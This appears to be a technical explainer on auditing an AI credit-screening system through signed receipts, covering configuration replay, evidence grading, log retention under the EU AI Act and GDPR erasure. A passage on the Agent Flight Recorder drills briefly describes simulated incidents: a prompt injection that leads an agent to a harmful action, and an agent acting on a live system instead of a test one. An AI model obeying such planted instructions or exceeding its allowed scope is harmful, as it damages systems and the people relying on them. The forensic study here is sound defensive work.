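The formats differ on how a stolen key affects earlier receipts. Under Abak's AIREP protocol, once a verifier's records show a key as revoked, every record signed with it drops to the lowest assurance class, whatever date the record carries. That would put the lender's genuine receipt for 3 March in the same class as the thief's forgeries. Abak notes that restoring a record's standing would require an independently authenticated time, which the classes do not provide for. The lender's timestamp token supplies such a time, so the auditor can accept the receipt for 3 March.

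### Replaying the configuration

The replay starts from the configuration in the first receipt and applies each recorded change in turn. T is the moment in question:

```
replay(T):
    changes = every "applied" or "rolled back" receipt that passed
              steps 1 to 3, sorted by effective_at
    current = manifest in the go-live receipt
    for each change in changes:
        if change.manifest_before != digest(current):
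            report an unrecorded change before this one
        if change.effective_at > T:
            return current
        current = stored manifest with digest change.manifest_after
        if no stored manifest has that digest:
            report "unverifiable" and stop
    return current
```

The program sorts by effective time, not by position in the chain, because staff may record an emergency change days late. For the same reason, it needs receipts issued after T as well as before. It ignores approvals because the lender may approve a change and never install it.

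For the refusal, T is 10:20 on 12 March. The replay starts with manifest c80f...6a31, which has a threshold of 0.70. The change of 3 March starts from that manifest and leads to 1f95...d2b8, which has a threshold of 0.80. The next configuration receipt, for the move to another region on 14 April, also starts from 1f95...d2b8. The move takes effect after T, so the replay returns the manifest with the 0.80 threshold.

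The match on 14 April is valuable because the lender signed that receipt with its third key, which the thief never had. But it does not rule out a change that somebody made and reversed in between. The nightly heartbeats limit the time for such a change to a few hours, although A signed the heartbeats from that week.

The auditor can also rerun the decision. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) describes a method for doing this with AI agents. It reloads a saved bundle of evidence and recomputes the digests, then separately reruns the fixed policy and reports the two results in different fields. Matching digests show only that nobody changed the saved evidence, so the rerun is needed to check that the policy still produces the recorded result. In the lender's case, a score of 0.74 leads to a refusal without referral at a threshold of 0.80 and to a referral at 0.70. The auditor has to take the score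 from the receipt, because another company hosts the language model that read the applicant's letter and may have changed the model since.

### The answers

The auditor grades each answer as *proved*, *supported* or *unsupported*. A proved answer follows from signatures, digests and timestamps that neither the thief nor the lender could have produced afterwards. A supported answer rests on several records that agree, but somebody could have falsified some of them or the auditor has to infer part of the answer. An unsupported answer rests only on the lender's word.

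| Question | Answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Did the lender record a rise to 0.80 on 3 March? | Yes | Proved |
| Was 0.80 in force on 12 March? | Yes | Supported |
| Whom did the lender record as the approver? | staff-0093, on 2 March | Proved |
| Did that employee approve it in person? | Probably | Supported |
| Did the system refuse the applicant without a referral? | Yes | Supported |
| Did the review of 24 March include this case? | No | Supported |
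| Did a manager look at the file in April, as the lender now says? | Unknown | Unsupported |

The two proved answers depend on receipts that A signed and the lender had timestamped before 10 March. They establish what the lender stated at the time. They also assume that the intruder copied the key on 10 March, not earlier, so the auditor should ask how the lender knows that date.

The answer about 12 March is based on the replay, the confirmations from all four servers on 3 March, and the heartbeats. Together these are strong evidence, but the lender's own software produced all of them. The approver's identity depends on the lender's login records and its list of staff numbers. The action receipt for the refusal carries A's signature from after the theft, but the applicant has the letter and the credit bureau logged an enquiry that morning.

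To check the review, the auditor hashes the list of 118 refusals, confirms that the digest matches the one in the review receipt, and finds the applicant's number on the list. The auditor then repeats the random draw, which puts the applicant 67th, but the officer examined only the first 40. The lender later revoked key B, which signed this receipt, as a precaution, but the officer's own security key also signed the review. The review of 11 May drew on later refusals. No other receipt mentions the case, but this does not prove that nobody looked at it.

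The review receipt may also lead to a problem the applicant did not ask about. The officer overruled 3 of the 40 refusals, and the lender set a 31 March deadline for following this up. If the pack contains new decisions for those three people but nothing about the other 78, including the applicant, then the lender has no record of looking for more wrong refusals, even though it knew by 24 March that the new threshold was producing them. That may help the applicant more than the date of the threshold change.

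### Invalid and unverifiable

Software that checks receipts should distinguish *invalid* receipts (a check failed) from *unverifiable* ones (a check could not finish, often because a file is missing). Gomes Marques forbids software from merging the two categories or passing a receipt whose checks did not finish.

An invalid receipt points to tampering or faulty software. If a receipt is unverifiable because a file is missing, the auditor requests the file from the lender, and the receipt may then turn out to be valid or invalid.

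If the auditor failed unverifiable receipts along with invalid ones, an honest lender that had lost one old file would look like a forger. Accepting unverifiable receipts would give a dishonest lender a reason to lose files. Even with separate verdicts, a lender that expects an "invalid" can delete the relevant manifest and get an "unverifiable" instead. The auditor should therefore record which files are missing and who had a duty to keep them, and count any suspicious pattern against the lender.

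Verifiers differ in the results they report. Alshammari and Bahsi's program returns only Accept or Reject, with the name of the first check that failed. It rejected all 17 faulty cases in their main diagnostic test, but it gives the same verdict for a missing file as for a forged signature, and a second problem can go unreported because only the first failure is named. Optional checks run only if the auditor turns them on. Bindschaedler and colleagues' verifier returns verified, tampered or incomplete.

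Abak's protocol goes further and gives each comparison between records one of five results: satisfied, failure, missing, not evaluated or indeterminate. A comparison is indeterminate, for example, when two records have incompatible outcomes and nothing shows which came first. The overall result is a failure if any comparison fails, and incomplete if none fails but some are unresolved.

Gomes Marques also says software should display its findings separately, not reduce them to a single yes or no. For the refusal of 12 March, the signature, link, timestamp and policy file all pass, and only the key's revocation counts against the receipt. An auditor who saw just "unverified" might discard the receipt instead of looking for the supporting letter.

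### Searching the records

An investigator also has to find the relevant records among thousands. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested whether their Agent Flight Recorder helps with this. They planted failures in three simulated incidents and compared five versions of the recorder. The simplest wrote plain JSON text, which they searched for keywords. The second stored each event in named fields, and the next three successively added a hash chain, Merkle trees and blockchain anchors.

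The first incident was a prompt injection, in which a malicious instruction hidden in a document leads an AI agent to take a harmful action. In the second, an agent acted on a live system instead of a test system. The table gives each search's precision, the share of its results that were correct:

| What the investigator looks for | Keyword search of the plain log | Search of named fields |
|---|---|---|
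| The safety check that evaluated the harmful command | 0.013 (1 of 79) | 1.0 |
| Whether one agent delegated the action to another | 0.077 (1 of 13) | 1.0 |
| The sequence of events from the document to the action | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| The step that read the test system's configuration | 0.5 (1 of 2) | 1.0 |

The third incident was a dispute between two organisations. Every version of the log contained the answer, but only the one with blockchain anchors let an outsider check it without trusting either side's key or server.

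The named fields, rather than the cryptography, improved the searches, since the version with fields and no hash chain did as well as the full system. Bindschaedler and colleagues attribute the plain log's failure on the sequence of events to its lack of hash-chain links, but the version with named fields had none either. The first comparison also gave the field search an advantage, because it looked for the exact rule, "destructive_command_check", while the keyword search looked for any mention of a policy evaluation or guardrail. A keyword search for the rule's name might have done nearly as well, if the plain log recorded that name.

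Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They wrote the queries themselves, for simulated failures, and no independent investigators took part. They ran each drill once, on synthetic data, and compared the recorder with plain JSON instead of a mature audit system. They add that part of the improvement comes from the search software and may not carry over to other configurations. The drills are a good reason to give "referral_threshold" its own field, but they do not show how much time an auditor would save.

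### Records held by two companies

The lender is the deployer of its screening system. Suppose another company, the provider, developed the system and hosts the model that reads applicants' letters. The lender's records show what it sent and received, and the provider's records show which model version answered.

To match their records, the lender and the provider need a shared identifier for each request. A random number is better than the application number, which would give the provider more information than it needs. The Asqav profile has a digest for matching records, but Gomes Marques warns that it does not prove that both sides handled the same data. If a program between the two companies altered a letter, the lender would sign the original and the provider would sign the altered version, and both chains would pass every check. As an optional remedy, the draft lets the receiver include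 a digest of the sender's whole signed record in its receipt, so that an auditor with both files can detect the change.

Such a digest also prevents a party from substituting a different genuine record. Alshammari and Bahsi tested this with a simulated insurance claim that cited the result of a medical scan. When they replaced the result with an earlier, valid one for the same patient and examination, their program rejected the claim.

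Differences between clocks can make events appear in the wrong order. On 3 March the lender logs that it sent a letter at 09:00:05 and received the answer at 09:00:08. The provider logs that it received the letter at 08:59:58 and answered at 09:00:00, so the letter seems to have arrived seven seconds before the lender sent it. By the lender's clock, the letter cannot have arrived before 09:00:05 and the answer cannot have left after 09:00:08, so the provider's clock must be seven to eight seconds behind the lender's. A second letter, which the provider logged at 08:59:55, therefore arrived between 09:00:02 and 09:00:03 by the lender's clock, just after the new threshold took effect, although the provider's log places it just before. The auditor should repeat the calculation for each period, because clocks drift.

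The provider may refuse to hand over its records, for example to protect trade secrets. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event under its own key, so a company can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand and keep the rest encrypted. This works only if the company cooperates in choosing the keys. A court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read every event in it. If the provider supplies nothing, comparisons that need its records are unverifiable, and the lender can only rely on its contract with the provider or turn to a regulator that can demand both sets of records.

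### How long the evidence lasts

The EU AI Act requires both companies to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19(1), reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, applies to providers, and Article 26(6) applies to deployers. Each covers only logs under that company's own control, so neither requires the lender to keep a copy of the provider's logs.

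Gomes Marques counts the six months from the date of the action, which gives these dates for the lender:

| Receipt | Earliest deletion | Still there on 21 September? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold change, 3 March | 3 September | No |
| Refusal, 12 March | 12 September | No |
| Review, 24 March | 24 September | Yes |

A lender that deleted every record at the earliest permitted date would still have a signed review of a list that includes the applicant, but no receipt for the refusal or the threshold. These duties start only in December 2027, but the same timing would apply to a complaint made then. Six months is a minimum, and if applicants can contest a refusal for longer, a retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose" should arguably be longer too.

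Other laws, such as banks' financial services rules, often require longer retention. Where no more specific rule applies, Gomes Marques recommends that financial companies keep records for 1,827 days, which is five years with two leap days. EU anti-money-laundering law also sets a five-year period, but counts it from the end of the business relationship. From July 2027, a new regulation will let authorities add up to five more years. A refused applicant may never have had a business relationship with the lender, so this rule may not cover refusals.

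Flux Point Studios, a vendor, contrasts the six-month retention period for logs with Article 18, which requires providers to keep a system's documentation for ten years. In 2031 an auditor might therefore be able to see how the provider designed the system but not how the lender had configured it on a given day. Configuration receipts are few and small, so the lender should keep them for as long as the provider must keep the documentation. Gomes Marques's draft is inconsistent on retention. It lets a deployer delete receipts after six months if it has no legal duty to keep them longer, but also requires it to be able to produce a pack for any period since the system went live.

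When the lender deletes old receipts, the oldest remaining receipt will refer to a deleted one. The lender should keep that deleted receipt's digest and sign a new receipt stating which receipts it deleted and under which rule. Otherwise, an auditor cannot tell routine deletion from concealment. When a complaint arrives, the lender should immediately stop deleting records related to it.

Incomplete records can still narrow down what happened. Tallam's *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes this a design goal. Reconstruction succeeded in every trial of its reference implementation, though the trials covered only the core of the policy software and no live agent. At the lender, if only the receipt for 14 April and its manifests survived, the auditor could still see that the threshold was 0.80 just before the move, but would need other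 evidence to tell whether it was already 0.80 on 12 March.

### Erasing personal data

Long retention can conflict with a person's right to have their data erased. The receipt formats resolve this by having the lender keep the receipt with its digest but delete the stored application and letter, or destroy the key that encrypts them. The chain stays intact, and the receipt still shows when the lender made a decision and under which policy.

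People disagree about whether this is enough, because the digest may itself be personal data. The EU's board of data protection authorities (EDPB, 2026) addresses the question for blockchains, which have no standard way to delete an entry. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), the board's final guidelines treat even a salted or keyed digest as personal data, and the board warns that destroying the key to encrypted data works only until somebody breaks the encryption.

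The guidelines are more favourable to commitments that hide their content perfectly. In such a scheme, any other content could produce the same commitment with some random value, so once the lender deletes the original content and its random value, even unlimited computing power could not recover the content. A salted SHA-256 digest has no such guarantee, but in practice nobody can guess a long random salt, so the digest reveals nothing useful after the lender deletes the salt.

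Athenas Zephyr Consulting asked the board during its consultation whether a keyed digest becomes anonymous once its key is gone. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the final guidelines for not saying when hashing or encryption amounts to anonymisation, particularly after the EU Court of Justice's recent ruling in *EDPS v Single Resolution Board*. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining data can still be linked to a person.

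The lender's chain is an ordinary file, so the guidelines do not apply to it directly, but the argument about digests does. The lender can reduce the risk by using a separate random salt or encryption key for each applicant. In the Flight Recorder, the software computes each event's key from a batch key, so it can recompute a deleted event key as long as the batch key exists. Deleting the batch key makes every other event in the batch unreadable too, and the lender would also have to deal with the master secret from which the software computes the batch key.

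Deletion must also cover the copies that the custodian and auditors hold, and the remaining fields must not identify the applicant. Anyone who has the letter could still identify the applicant from a refusal at 10:20 with a score of 0.74. The lender should not erase the file while the complaint is open, and the GDPR allows the lender to keep data it needs for legal claims.

### What a valid receipt does not prove

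Suppose the receipt for 3 March passes every check. Gomes Marques lists a dozen things that a valid receipt does not prove, and several matter here.

First, the signature doesn't prove that the lender described the event truthfully. The recorded reason for the change is a backlog of more than ten working days. If the backlog was really four days and the lender wanted to cut staff, the signature would still be valid. The auditor would need the work queue from February to check the backlog.

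A valid receipt also does not prove that the policy was sound. The pack shows that staff-0093 approved the configuration after a test found nine applications that staff had accepted and the software would have refused. Whether a shorter queue justified such refusals is a question about lending and fairness, which an auditor cannot settle by checking digests.

It also doesn't prove that the change took effect. Abak's protocol keeps separate records of a decision, the delivery of the instruction, its execution and the observed result, because none of these guarantees the next. It also records whether the observer was independent of whoever carried out the action. The lender's confirmation of 3 March came from the servers that had just received the change, so the observer was not independent. The work queue provides better evidence. In the February test, the new threshold cut applications going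 to staff by more than two thirds. If referrals did not fall sharply after 3 March, the auditor should doubt that the new threshold was applied to decisions.
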